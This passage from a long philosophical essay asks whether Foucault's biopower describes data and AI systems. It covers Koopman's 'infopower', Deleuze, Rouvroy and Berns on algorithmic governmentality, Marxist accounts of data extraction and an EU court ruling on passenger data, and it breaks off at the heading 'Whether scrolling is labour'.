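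Personality testing began in 1917. Psychologists came to define personality as a finite set of measurable traits that they could score from a questionnaire. In 1936 Gordon Allport and H. S. Odbert compiled a list of 17,953 English words for traits. The philosopher Daniel W. Smith, also writing in Syndicate, takes Koopman to claim that strictly speaking nobody had a "personality" before psychologists gave it a format. In McWhorter's less stark reading, our personalities are products of information technology and also truths about us.

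The third history concerns house prices. In *The Appraisal of Real Estate* (1924), Frederick Babcock proposed a valuation model in which racial and religious factors affected residential values by amounts an appraiser could compute. Just over ten years later he was chief underwriter of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the agency that insured home loans. The FHA's 1938 manual included a form for calculating a property's value, which required the valuer to rate the location by finding out whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived nearby and predicting whether they would move in. According to Our Data Ourselves, private appraisers had perfected these methods before government-backed lenders adopted them.

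From these histories Koopman concludes that infopower took shape in the United States between 1913 and 1938, a decade before Shannon published his theory and well before electronic computers came into general use. Smith suspects that we recognise the birth certificate as an early case only in hindsight, because computers have taught us to see information everywhere. He has a point about the word "information", because later theory has changed how we understand it. But officials in 1919 already described proof of identity as a practical problem and treated a standard record as the solution, so the practice is not a product of hindsight.

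### One box on a survey form

The clearest example of a format's effects comes from a 1935 manual, *Technique for a Real Property Survey*, which the FHA produced with the Works Progress Administration, a federal employment agency. Survey workers filled in a copy of "Form B" for every dwelling, recording up to 29 pieces of data. Koopman examines Box N, "Race of Household", and the instructions for completing it. The box's design has several effects even before any data is collected.

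- Race appears on a form about dwellings, so it becomes a fact about a house that an appraiser can look up.
- The box has three options: white, Negro and other. All households that are neither white nor black fall into one category.
- The worker may make only one entry, so a mixed household cannot appear as mixed.
- If any member other than a servant is not white, the worker must assign the whole household to that member's race. One black spouse or grandchild makes the household black, while a black maid who lives in the house makes no difference.
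- The form records neither occupation nor education, so a black doctor's household looks the same as any other black household of the same kind.

An invented street of 20 four-person households, with no servants, shows how these rules affect the figures. Sixteen households are entirely white, two are entirely black, and two have three white members and one black member. Ten of the 80 residents, or 12.5 per cent, are black, but 4 of the 20 households, or 20 per cent, count as black on Form B. The worker has made no mistake, and a lender who reads the total cannot work out the lower figure from it.

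A valuer who had never visited the street could then take its racial composition from a map or table and enter it in the location rating. A poor rating made mortgages harder to get, and buyers, sellers and agents began to expect lower prices there, which seemed to confirm the rating. The sociologist Rose Helper described this in 1969 as a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is fastening in both senses, since the household is stuck with one entry and distant banks can make decisions about the household quickly.

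Koopman argues that data formats let racism spread through lending on a scale and at a speed that earlier racists could not have imagined. His evidence shows how they did this, but he does not estimate how much lending would have changed if the form had been different. Officials who wanted to refuse black applicants could have found other means. But the form certainly made refusal uniform and impersonal, so that a clerk with no strong views could carry it out.

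### Methods, concepts and "biopower-hunting"

Someone could accept all of this and still call it biopower, since the FHA was sorting a population. Koopman rejects that label partly on methodological grounds. In *Two Uses of Michel Foucault in Political Theory* (2015), he criticises Giorgio Agamben for "biopower-hunting", or starting with the concept and looking for cases of it.

The criticism rests on a distinction between Foucault's methods and his concepts, which Koopman draws in *Michel Foucault's Critical Empiricism Today*. Genealogy is a method for investigating how a practice that now seems necessary came about through many connected events that could have gone differently. Discipline and biopower are concepts, the results Foucault reached when he applied his methods to prisons, medicine and sexuality. A historian could write a genealogy of credit reports without mentioning biopower,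 and a theorist could call credit reports biopower without doing any archival research. Koopman thinks theorists often apply the concepts without the research, and that this teaches us little because they already know what the answer will be. Agamben, for example, holds that Western politics was biopolitics from its origin, so no case could count against his view.

Foucault had made a similar complaint in his 1979 lectures, objecting to an "inflationary" style of criticism that made analyses interchangeable. He insisted that the welfare state had neither the same form nor the same origin as the Nazi state. Koopman prefers to follow Ian Hacking, who used Foucault's way of working to study the history of counting. On Koopman's account, infopower developed within biopower, because nobody can manage a population before counting it. Record-keeping later became important in its own right. He mentions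 trade in repackaged mortgage debt, which depends on complex data and has very little to do with managing a population.

This rule about method does not by itself favour infopower, since researchers who examine the case first might find that biopower fits it well. In Syndicate, Koopman says he kept asking himself whether biopower fit his own material while writing the book. He found that Foucault's concepts explained some aspects of that material but not many of its most important functions and effects.

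### Gamez's objections

Gamez admires Koopman's histories and agrees that critics should study data structures as well as algorithms. He also accepts that people can layer birth certificates and racial categories on top of older forms of power, but he doubts that fastening is itself a form of power in Foucault's sense.

Koopman fears that theorists will stretch one concept over everything, but Gamez's first objection comes from the opposite fear, an "explosion of powers". Writers have already proposed datapower, metric power, psycho-power, expository power, ontopower and geontopower, among others. If every new technique or aim brings a new power and a new kind of subject, these words no longer mean what they meant in Foucault. Gamez adds that the best evidence for Foucault's methods is that the concepts they produced still help us understand situations he never studied. If biopower was already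 giving way to something else when Foucault described it, we have less reason to trust those methods.

He uses email to show where this leads. Email has changed how people communicate, what they can do and how they relate to authority, and one could write a detailed genealogy of it, but nobody would conclude that we now face "mailpower". The example is apt, since Koopman himself illustrates fastening with an email address. But Koopman has a reasonable answer. Email is one case of fastening among many, as musket drill is one case of discipline. Foucault didn't need the term "drillpower", but a general term was still useful because schools, barracks and workshops turned out to have something in common.

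Gamez then argues that a form of power in Foucault's sense must involve a way of knowing and a kind of self, each bound up with the other, and that a new form must bring new versions of both. He thinks infopower brings neither. Koopman's example of the new self is the social media profile, which makes users present themselves in categories prepared by a company. Gamez replies that all social interaction supplies categories that make some ways of presenting oneself possible and prevent others. On knowledge, he complains that Koopman largely leaves out the epistemology of data. For Gamez, data in the sense that matters today is digital, meaning that a computer can process it as numbers. He sees the contents of old card catalogues and tables as little different from simple facts, and relying on facts was not new. Koopman separates data from the digital because he thinks a focus on computers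 hides how long people have lived with formatted records.

### Whether the histories pass the test

Personality testing comes closest to passing. It introduced a way of knowing people that treats character as a set of scores on a list of traits, and people eagerly took the tests and learned to describe themselves in those terms. But personality testing could also be classed as discipline. Disciplinary institutions had long examined individuals and kept files on them, and a score for dominance, for example, means little until it is compared with other people's scores, that is, with a norm. According to McWhorter, Koopman answers that discipline identifies individuals by how they develop, while infopower identifies them by their traits. The difference is real, but it seems a narrow basis for separating two forms of power.

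There is good evidence that birth registration produced a new kind of knowledge. A certificate replaced a parent's or neighbour's word as proof of who someone was, and other documents came to depend on it. As Erlenbusch-Anderson notes in Syndicate, a person needs identity documents to get a social security number, and needs other documents to get those, so the records are used to verify one another. The evidence for a new kind of self is thinner, since Americans already had names, parents and birthdays before 1903. Corey McCall, another critic in the symposium, wanted the book to explain why people desire to become subjects of data. Koopman prefers to look at what people do, and points to how eager they were for the Social Security Board to enumerate them. Their eagerness shows that they cooperated, but many may only have wanted a pension.

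Racial appraisal has the gravest consequences of the three cases but does worst on Gamez's test. A survey worker filled in Box N, and the family living there may not have known what the entry was, let alone come to see themselves differently because of it. Foucault's smallpox example has the same weakness. Gamez could reply that a form of power must create a new self in some instances but not all, and that biopower does so through sexuality. By that standard, infopower does so through personality testing, and the remaining dispute is whether discipline already covers personality testing.

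So the histories fall just short of Gamez's test, but they show, as his account of continuity does not, that a format has effects of its own that nobody could work out from the purpose of the organisation using it. A health service and a mortgage lender could both use Box N, and both would lose the mixed households.

### What follows for AI

If Koopman is right, AI did not create this power, because clerks exercised it with paper forms a century ago. Using personal data would not by itself make AI a form of biopower. A model that scores loan applicants, for example, would extend infopower. Machine learning would mainly let an organisation do more, and do it faster, with people whom formats had already tied to their records.

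Some systems would exercise both biopower and the power of formats. Koopman's 2021 article opens with the restrictions that governments imposed during the coronavirus pandemic based on statistical forecasts. Those forecasts depended on formatted data, but they were used to limit illness in whole populations, which is a clear case of biopower. The health insurer that sends nurses to members with high risk scores would also exercise both. Koopman's view also suggests a remedy, which is to contest the formats. He thinks this is easier than contesting algorithms, because people who cannot write software can still say which options a menu should have.

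The theory explains less about why organisations want the data. Paur thinks it needs to account for extraction, in which companies and researchers treat data as a raw material they can take without owing anything to the people and places it came from.

Current AI also makes the idea of a format harder to apply, because many models learn from ordinary text and photographs, which have no boxes to fill in. All data has some structure, which is why Koopman calls the label "unstructured data" misleading, but a paragraph in a doctor's notes constrains a patient far less than Box N constrained a household. The constraint becomes stronger again when an organisation uses a model to turn such notes into database entries, with software filling in the box instead of a clerk.

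Inferred categories are a bigger problem for the theory. The entries on a birth certificate are fixed, but the online marketers John Cheney-Lippold studied keep revising what "male" means as behaviour changes, and visitors to a site may never learn how the software has classified them. Koopman's histories concern categories that people could read and sometimes dispute, whereas Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns start from profiles that people need not recognise as their own.

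## The case that algorithms govern without norms or subjects

The idea that power might stop dealing with whole persons is older than machine learning. Gilles Deleuze argued in *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990) that the disciplinary institutions Foucault studied were giving way to looser, more continuous forms of control. Rouvroy and Berns later described in much more detail how data systems might govern people, and concluded that such systems work without a norm and without a subject who understands herself in relation to one.

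### Moulds and passwords

Deleuze argued that discipline happens in enclosed places. A person passes from the family to the school, then to the barracks, the factory and perhaps the hospital or prison, and starts from zero in each. He thought these institutions were finished, however long they took to close, and that forms of control that work outside enclosures had been replacing them since the Second World War. He compared an enclosure to a mould, which gives everyone a fixed shape, and control to "a self-deforming cast" that changes from one moment to the next. For example, the corporation keeps adjusting each salary to merit, which sets employees against one another, and continuous training replaces school.

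The older institutions identified a person by a signature, and by a number that marked a place in the mass. Deleuze, like Gamez, links this pairing to Foucault's pastoral power, but he thinks passwords that grant or refuse access have replaced it. In his account, individuals have become "dividuals", divisible into separate pieces of data, and masses have become samples and markets. He uses an example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents need an electronic card to leave their flat, street or district, and where the card might not work on a certain day or between certain hours. Deleuze thinks the barrier matters less than the computer that tracks where everybody is.

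One of his examples comes close to biopower. He describes a new medicine "without doctor or patient", which identifies people at risk and works with a code instead of a body. The insurer that sends a nurse to anyone with a score above 0.10 does something similar. The essay's predictions have held up only moderately well. Courts do use the electronic tags he mentions, but schools, hospitals and prisons still exist more than three decades after he predicted their end. Many now combine enclosure with continuous monitoring, so a patient on a ward can also have a risk score.

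Later readers of Deleuze have tried to explain how control works without confining people. In *Deleuze's Postscript on the Societies of Control*, which updates Deleuze's essay for the age of big data, Brusseau argues that control coerces people through incentives they enjoy and has little need for prohibitions. Cameron Shackell, an information systems researcher, gives the example of the smartphone, which makes suggestions and rewards users who follow them.

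### Government in three stages

Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, define algorithmic governmentality as governing through the automated collection and analysis of massive amounts of data to model, anticipate and influence what people might do. They divide it into three stages and say it works best when the stages merge.

First, governments, companies and scientists collect data of every kind, mostly by default and, as with Fourcade and Healy's data imperative, before they know what they will use it for. People leave these traces behind rather than hand them over, so the collection involves neither theft nor real consent. Each trace, cut off from the situation that produced it, also looks trivial and therefore objective.

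Software then searches the data for correlations. In traditional statistics a researcher formed a hypothesis and tested it, but here the hypotheses come out of the data. If people who shop late at night repay loans slowly, a lender can use the pattern without a theory of why. Rouvroy and Berns do not object to correlations as such, but they want the people who use them to keep doubting them and to watch for predictions that help bring about what they predict. They also think that politics, especially when it pools risks, means refusing to act on correlations alone.

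In the last stage, an organisation matches individuals to profiles and acts on their surroundings before they decide. Rouvroy and Berns give the example of a traveller looking for a flight from Brussels to Pisa in three days' time. An airline's website offers her a ticket for €180. She finds nothing cheaper elsewhere and returns half an hour later to a price of €230. The site has profiled her as a "captive traveller", and the increase alarms her into buying at once. On another computer she would still see €180. Nobody has forbidden her anything or tried to persuade her. Rouvroy said in a 2014 seminar, published as Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016), *The Digital Regime of Truth*, that such systems affect people "at the level of reflex rather than at the level of reflexivity". Rouvroy and Berns name no airline and report no systematic test, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not establish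 how common it is.

### Why the average and the subject drop out

The nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet wrote of an "average man", who both described a population and served as an ideal for it. The officials managing smallpox in Foucault's account also needed an average, the overall death rate. Rouvroy and Berns think a profile needs no average as a reference point. In the interview *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, Rouvroy (2020) said that "the very idea of average disappears." A profile, in their account, relates measurements to one another, changes as new data arrive and can include whatever is most peculiar to a person.

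The older kind of norm also existed before the behaviour it governed. A legislature publishes a law, and anyone willing to risk the penalty can break it and argue the matter in court. Rouvroy and Berns argue that nobody can know the statistical norm beforehand, because people's behaviour keeps altering it. Errors do not discredit it either. If officials aim to miss no terrorist, they do not treat a wrongly suspected passenger as a failure, and they use the case to refine the profiles. The traveller to Pisa cannot break the rule that raised her fare, or complain that someone misapplied it, because nobody has stated it.

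They call this government without a subject because people have no relationship with the "statistical double" on which organisations act. Confession made believers examine their souls, law made people think of themselves as holders of rights, and even the average man gave people a standard to differ from. Nobody asks the person behind a profile to account for herself, so she has no chance to endorse or oppose the rule. They do not claim that people are losing their individuality, and they point out that social media have made many people obsessed with presenting themselves.

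If this is right, such systems fail Rabinow and Rose's test for biopower, which requires subjectification, and depart from normalisation as Foucault explained it in his 1978 lectures. Rouvroy and Berns place algorithmic governmentality close to the security mechanisms of those lectures, but argue that it also breaks with them. The two are more alike than Rouvroy and Berns suggest, because the norm in Foucault's smallpox example was not set in advance either, and it also changed. The new element would be the lack of any overall rate with which to compare a person or a group.

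### People and machines as programmable information

The philosopher Jesús Ayala (2026), in *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, agrees that discipline and biopolitics do not cover these systems. But he thinks Rouvroy and Berns left out the machines, which people also govern. He proposes the term "datapolitics" for a power that acts on the capacity to do things and treats it as probabilities a computer can calculate. Its instruments, "programming devices", arrange in advance what someone or something is likely to do. Ayala counts both people and generative AI systems such as ChatGPT as its subjects.

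Foucault would have objected to extending his concept of power to machines. He reserved "power" for relations between free subjects and used "capacity" for what people do to things. Ayala considers this exclusion of machines itself an exercise of power. Foucault advised studying power through the resistance it meets, so Ayala looks for resistance in the machine and finds it in the randomness of its output.

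A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when *T* is 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 when *T* is 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 when *T* is 2. Because the draw is random, the answer can stray from what the user wanted. Ayala counts this as resistance when the user insists on an exact result and has to reword the request. Companies limit the straying in advance through the temperature and further training, and they use people's exchanges with the model to make later answers fit demands better.

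Ayala anticipates the objection that his argument treats software as a person. He says resistance doesn't require intention, only something that forces the other side to adjust. By that standard, a stiff drawer also resists, and Foucault's distinction between governing people and handling things disappears. A developer can also remove the randomness by turning down one setting, but no employer has that kind of control over strikers.

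His case for datapolitics among human beings is more conventional, and stronger. He says datapolitics began before machine learning, when states and firms first used computers to build databases on people and predict their conduct. He also makes good points against his predecessors. Deleuze's word "control" is too broad, since surveillance and regulation are also forms of control. Rouvroy and Berns borrow "governmentality" from Foucault, who used it to include the making of subjects, but they deny that algorithmic governmentality makes any, so they cannot explain how resistance could arise from within it. Ayala's description of generative AI raises a further problem for their account, because companies apply a norm when they train their models towards answers they consider acceptable.

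### Where norms enter a classifier

Rouvroy and Berns concede that people design these systems and build their own expectations into them. An invented example shows how much they are conceding. A border agency wants to interview visitors who may overstay. It has records of 10,000 past visitors, half from region A and half from region B. Its classifier uses only a visitor's region and whether they booked late, because (as Koopman would stress) those are the fields on the agency's form. In each region, 1,000 people booked late.

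Somebody first has to decide which outcome to predict. Suppose 240 of 2,000 visitors who booked late and 160 of 8,000 who booked early stayed longer than permitted. The rates are 12 and 2 per cent, so late booking looks like a strong warning sign. But most of these people overstayed by only a few days. Only 20 late bookers and 80 early bookers overstayed by more than a month, which is 1 per cent of each group. Late bookers are therefore a risky group if the agency predicts any overstay, but not if it predicts long ones. The choice depends on which breaches the agency thinks matter.

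The agency chooses any overstay as the outcome to predict and takes a training label for each past visitor from its officers' files. Visitors from the two regions overstayed equally often, but officers checked everyone from region A and only half of those from region B. The agency assumes that anyone without a recorded overstay left on time. The classifier then scores each profile at its recorded overstay rate.

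| Profile | Visitors | Actual overstays | Recorded overstays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, booked late | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 0.12 |
| Region B, booked late | 1,000 | 120 | 60 | 0.06 |
| Region A, booked early | 4,000 | 80 | 80 | 0.02 |
| Region B, booked early | 4,000 | 80 | 40 | 0.01 |

Visitors from region A score twice as high as visitors from region B who behaved the same way. The classifier has turned the officers' view of who needed checking into a difference between travellers.

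Each score is also an average, as Ben's was in the insurance example. Suppose engineers code an overstay as 1 and a timely departure as 0, and train a model to minimize its squared errors. For any group with identical profiles, the best single prediction is the average of the group's outcomes. Adding variables makes the groups smaller, but the model still estimates an average.

Finally, the agency sets a threshold for interviewing visitors. Suppose next year's visitors behave like last year's. With a threshold of 0.10, the agency interviews 1,000 people, all from region A, of whom 120 would have overstayed and 880 would have left on time. With a threshold of 0.05, it interviews 2,000, of whom 240 would have overstayed and 1,760 would have left on time. The lower threshold therefore identifies 120 more overstayers but adds 880 needless interviews, or about seven for each additional overstayer.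 The agency can't determine from correlations whether that trade-off is fair.

At least one public authority has taken a position on such trade-offs and treats false positives as failures. The European Union's data protection supervisor, commenting on the rules for ETIAS, a system for screening travellers who do not need a visa, wanted risk indicators that wrongly identify as few innocent people as possible (EDPS, 2021).

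The example narrows Rouvroy and Berns's claim to one about who can see the norms. Officials made all three choices, but a visitor from region A learns only that she has an interview. D'Alembert could criticize Bernoulli's argument for inoculation because he had read it, but the visitor has been given no comparable argument to criticize.

### Clusters at the border

Some systems have no chosen outcome and so come closer to what Rouvroy and Berns describe. In *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives*, Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche (2024) examine the European Union's plans for digital borders. Their sources are mainly strategy papers, legislation and experimental projects, which show more about how officials intend to sort travellers than about what happens at border posts. A 2020 European Commission strategy allowed for software that groups visa and travel applications by "learned"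 similarity. The software treats each application as a point in a space with a dimension for every variable, and groups points that lie close together into what Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche call "clusters". Nobody names the clusters beforehand, and their boundaries can shift as data come in.

Norms enter here as well, though later, when people select the variables and the measure of closeness and decide which cluster's members to send for questioning. But clusters cause a serious problem for collective claims. Census classes and racial categories are often unjust, but they are stable and public, so people can recognise one another as members, dispute the category or make demands in its name. Members of a cluster may share no trait they would recognise and have no way to find one another. Rouvroy compares them to the customers behind an online bookshop's recommendations, a community whose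 members will never meet.

Discrimination law faces the same problem, since it protects people through categories such as race and sex. Software that singles people out by a shifting combination of booking habits, addresses and occupations could burden mainly one ethnic group without using ethnicity.

ETIAS is less fluid than this. By law, its risk indicators combine facts such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation, and the Commission must review the underlying risks at least every six months. Most of these categories would have been familiar to a nineteenth-century census clerk. Travellers know their own entries, even if they do not know which combinations count as risky. ETIAS also screens for "high epidemic risk", so it shares a purpose that Foucault described, protecting a population from disease. Officials can therefore use such profiles to pursue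 a biopolitical aim.

Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche see more promise in responding to clustering by staying opaque to the systems than by restoring the autonomous individual of liberal law. Drawing on Black studies, they argue that this figure took shape through the exclusion of enslaved people. Opacity may protect someone whom a camera would otherwise track, but it does not help a traveller who must supply her data to get permission to enter.

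### A lawsuit over passenger data

People do organise against these systems, and sometimes they win. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged the European Union's 2016 directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. The directive requires the authorities to process these records systematically, and they use them to look for risky passengers. *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* examines how the association got the case before the EU's Court of Justice and how far the action was strategic, which usually means that claimants hope to change the law for everyone.

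On 21 June 2022, the CJEU ruled that states may use the directive's powers only as far as strictly necessary, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). States may not process data on flights within the EU unless they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat.

The ruling also interpreted the directive's provision that lets authorities compare passengers with "pre-determined" criteria. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes the Court's finding that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. The Court thus required people to fix the norm before applying it, whereas Rouvroy and Berns thought statistical government could not have such a norm. Because a law can forbid systems that change their own norms, using them is a design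 choice.

The victory was limited. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), EDRi regretted that the directive itself had survived, so authorities could go on screening passengers who fly into or out of the Union. The Ligue also had an easier task than the members of a cluster would have, because it objected to the screening of air passengers in general, and people who fly know they belong to that group. To show that the criteria singled out people with a hidden combination of traits, it would first have had to find out what the criteria were.

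## The case that data extraction absorbs life as a whole

Rouvroy and Berns explain how organisations can act on people through data, but they say less about why organisations collect so much of it. Marxist writers answer that collecting it makes money. At their most ambitious, they argue that AI brings life itself under government, because companies can now use a record of almost anything people do, from sleeping to chatting with friends, as raw material. The argument starts from a distinction that Karl Marx drew in the 1860s between two ways of running a workshop.

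### From the workshop to social life

For Marx, capital is money that its owner uses to make more money, and subsumption is the absorption of an activity into capital. In *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, he calls subsumption formal when an employer takes charge of work that people go on doing much as before, and real once employers change the work itself.

Suppose a shoemaker who used to work for himself now earns a wage in someone else's workshop. He still makes a pair of shoes in two hours with the same tools, but the employer supervises him and owns the shoes. If his work covers his wage after 6 hours, the employer gains 4 hours of unpaid work in a 10-hour day and 6 in a 12-hour day. Because the method stays the same, the employer can increase this gain only by getting more work out of the shoemaker.

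Then the employer buys machines and divides the job among cutters, stitchers and finishers, so that a pair takes one hour of labour. While rival workshops still need two hours, the price stays near the old level, and a 12-hour day produces shoes that sell for about as much as 24 hours' work did before. The wage is still worth 6 hours of labour, so the employer gains 18 (ignoring leather and machines). This advantage disappears once his rivals buy the same machines. But if the things workers live on become cheaper in the same way, the wage might be worth only 5 hours, which leaves employers 7 of the 12. The search for profit now determines the shoemaker's tools, skills and pace.

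The literary theorist Michael Hardt and the philosopher Antonio Negri argue in *Biopolitical Production*, a chapter of their book *Empire* (2000), that real subsumption has extended from work to social life and now takes in "the social bios itself" (*bios* is Greek for life). They take from Deleuze the idea that control has spread beyond the school and the factory, and from Foucault the idea that power administers life. They add that power can command a whole population only if each person takes it up willingly, so they define biopower as power that "regulates social life from its interior".

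Hardt and Negri's view of labour leads to the same conclusion. They think immaterial labour increasingly fills the central role in producing profit that factory workers once had. They define it as industrial work coordinated through information networks, work with symbols such as analysis and problem solving, and work that produces feelings, such as care or entertainment. People do this work by talking, cooperating and looking after one another, which they also do at home, so it becomes hard to say where production stops and the rest of life begins. Hardt and Negri argue that large companies produce needs, relationships and ways of thinking as well as goods, and that "nothing escapes money".

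Hardt and Negri complain that Foucault never explained who or what drives the system of biopower. They answer that it is driven by the cooperation of ordinary people, whom they call the multitude, and so they expect resistance to arise everywhere. Karakilic, who is sympathetic to this hope, notes that they profoundly change Foucault's concepts by combining them with Marx's. Foucault's biopolitics dealt with matters such as births and illness, but Hardt and Negri use the word for the production of society in general.

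### Who takes what, and for what purpose

*Empire* appeared before smartphones and social media gave companies a detailed record of the activities it describes. Later writers have explained more precisely how companies profit from such records, including the business scholar Zuboff in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare data collection to colonial conquest in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). In *The Biopolitical Public Domain* (2017), the legal scholar Julie Cohen asks how the law came to treat personal data as free to take.

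| Account | What organisations take | Who takes it | What they use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuboff | Behavioural data beyond what a service needs | Technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon | Predicting behaviour, selling the predictions and steering what people do |
| Couldry and Mejias | Human life itself, as data from everyday social relations | Mainly companies, often with the help of states | Profit, and a new social order built on continuous tracking |
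| Cohen | Personal information that nobody is thought to own | Platforms, data brokers and advertisers | Patterns that help them to manage groups of consumers |

The historian Kenneth Lipartito summarises Zuboff's "behavioural surplus" as the data that companies collect beyond what they need to provide a service. They use it to make products that predict what people will do. A search engine, for example, needs a query to return results, but it can also keep the spelling mistakes, the time of day and the links the user ignored, and use them to sell advertising.

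Zuboff thinks that selling predictions leads to what she calls instrumentarian power, because a company can predict behaviour most reliably by shaping it. Warnsholdt (2021), in *Wie ist Geschichte a priori möglich?*, compares this with Kant's remark that a soothsayer can know history in advance if he brings about the events he foretells. According to Warnsholdt, Zuboff also expects people to conform before anyone asks them to. How much companies can change behaviour is a matter for evidence. In a shorter article, Zuboff (2019) insists that the cause is an economic logic and not digital technology, which could have different effects under other arrangements. A review published by Collective Action in Tech quotes her definition of instrumentarian power, which is about using behaviour "for the purposes of modification, prediction, monetization, and control" and does not mention birth, illness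 or death.

Couldry and Mejias make the broader claim that companies take more than a surplus. They argue that companies arrange friendships, journeys, work and exercise so that each produces data, then treat the data as a naturally occurring resource. They call this colonialism and say they do not mean it as a metaphor. In their view, appropriating life through data has the same function as the earlier appropriation of land and labour, and may prepare the way for a new stage of capitalism, as colonial wealth did for industrial capitalism.

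Cohen gives the most specific account of how data extraction became possible. In 1994 Lou Montulli of the browser company Netscape devised the cookie, a small piece of code that lets a website recognise a returning visitor. Before that, a company generally needed a relationship with a customer to collect new data about her. Cookies let anyone with an internet server collect it, including third parties the visitor had never heard of. Bills to restrict hidden tracking died in committee in three successive sessions of the United States Congress. The Federal Trade Commission then relied on its general power to police unfair and deceptive practices, so the main protection became a long privacy policy that people were supposed to read and accept.

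Cohen compares the result to a public domain, a stock of material that nobody owns and anyone may use. No statute created this public domain. Lawmakers repeatedly declined to make data a form of property, but companies protect the data they collect through trade secrecy and confidential contracts. A data broker can therefore take a person's records without paying her and still sue a rival who takes them from the broker.

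She calls this public domain biopolitical because companies use it to describe and manage populations. They sell people in groups that share some characteristic, much as traders sell commodities, and seldom as individuals. This fits the part of Foucault's concept that concerns populations. The connection with life is weaker, because the companies in her main examples want to manage what people buy.

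### Public text and images for generative AI

Generative AI adds a new kind of raw material, because developers train models on text and pictures that people have put online. In *Undead Digital Labor and the General Intellect*, Terranova and de Zeeuw discuss whether these ideas apply to this material. De Zeeuw extends Cohen's public domain to the text that developers collect for language models, and asks whether they are plagiarising the "general intellect", Marx's phrase for a society's shared knowledge. On this view, developers take what people have written and invented and use it to build machines that do some of the same work.

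In *Vectors for Workers*, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2025) argues that AI tends towards monopoly because its developers can draw on all cooperative labour, communication and cultural heritage. Companies charge for models by the token, a unit of text that the software processes. Pasquinelli points out that workers who need these models for their jobs are paying to automate part of their own work.

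Zuboff's account is the worst fit for training AI models on published writing. A published recipe is not a by-product of using a service, because its author wrote it for others to read. The developer wants a model that can write recipes, not a forecast of what the author will do next. Couldry and Mejias's idea fits better because it covers the appropriation of social life in general. Cohen's explains why the material looked free to take, but she called it "biopolitical" because the purpose was to manage populations, which is no longer the case.

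Online text also differs legally from browsing records. A page that anyone can read usually still has a copyright owner, although Tiziana Terranova describes such text as "out there in the public domain". Nobody owns the fact that a woman visited a restaurant, but her review of it is her own work. A developer who copies the review for training normally needs either her permission or an exception in the applicable copyright law, and data protection law may also apply if the review identifies someone. According to Terranova, companies in practice either rely on the terms that users accept when they open an account or harvest the web.

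Terranova agrees that there would be no ChatGPT without this mass of text, but she doubts that AI is colonising humanity. She thinks language models show how repetitive much professional writing had already become. Academics were quick to use them for European Union grant applications, which follow a fixed form. She observes that automation mostly happens where labour is expensive, and has so far affected farm workers, carers and miners less. If so, AI is absorbing particular kinds of work at different speeds rather than life as a whole.

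### Describing everything

Rabinow and Rose objected to Hardt and Negri in 2006 that a concept of biopower this wide "can describe everything but analyse nothing". A vaccination campaign, a bank transfer and a film review would all count as biopower, so the concept has the same problem as Gamez's widened idea of wellbeing. Rabinow and Rose also point out that Foucault's term came out of about ten years of research on medicine, town planning and similar practices, and that he did not think biopower served a single group of interests. They think Hardt and Negri, by setting one global Empire against one multitude, avoid judging particular forms of biopolitics.

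Hardt and Negri could reply that Foucault himself connected biopolitics with profit. They quote him as saying that what matters most to capitalist society is "the biological, the somatic, the corporeal". Rabinow and Rose partly agree, accepting that an account of exploitation has to include what they call "biocapital", the ways in which companies make use of the living character of human beings. But both the quotation and the concession are about bodies, so they would cover a company that sells genetic tests, and perhaps one that profits from step counts, but not one that profits from office emails.

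A defender could also reply that Hardt and Negri describe a tendency for separate activities to merge over time. That claim would be testable if they said what would count against it, but they hold that no standpoint remains outside the system. An activity that nobody has yet turned into money then counts as one that soon will be, so no case could show that the theory was wrong. Koopman makes the same complaint about Agamben.

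### Taking from life and governing it

Marx distinguished between taking value from an activity and taking control of it. He describes moneylenders in India who advanced tools and raw materials to small producers at enormous interest. The lenders took unpaid labour, but the producers kept working in their traditional way, and Marx says that even formal subsumption had not yet taken place. He says the same of merchants who ordered goods from independent producers to sell, although he thought they came closer to formal subsumption.

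A company that buys location data from a phone app is in much the same position as the lender. It profits from a person's walk without changing her route or her reasons for taking it. By Marx's standard, then, a company can extract data from an activity without subsuming it.

Cohen's work contains a good answer to this. She compares data collection to industrial agriculture, in which growers choose grain varieties that suit the machines, and argues that platforms design their services so that people produce useful data. Menus of interests like those Koopman describes do this by getting users to sort themselves. Someone who posts holiday photographs at the hour when an app will show them to the most people has begun to adapt her holiday to the company's needs. The adaptation goes much further for a delivery rider whose app sets his route and pay, and his case is close to the shoemaker's after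 the machines arrive. Hardt and Negri treat subsumption as complete, but it is a matter of degree that varies between a walk, a holiday and a shift, and researchers can find out how far it has gone in a given activity.

Even a company that reorganises an activity does not necessarily govern a vital process. The delivery app manages the rider's work, and it affects his health if it pushes him to ride faster in the rain, but it does not manage riders' health. By contrast, India designed its Aadhaar system, another of Cohen's examples, partly to distribute rice and health services. The system gives each person an identification number linked to biometric data, so a failed fingerprint match could affect whether someone eats. Few readers of Foucault would hesitate to call this biopower, because an authority is using records of bodies to provide for a population. Writing in 2017, Cohen found mixed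 evidence on whether such schemes empower people or turn them into commodities.

### Whether scrolling is labour

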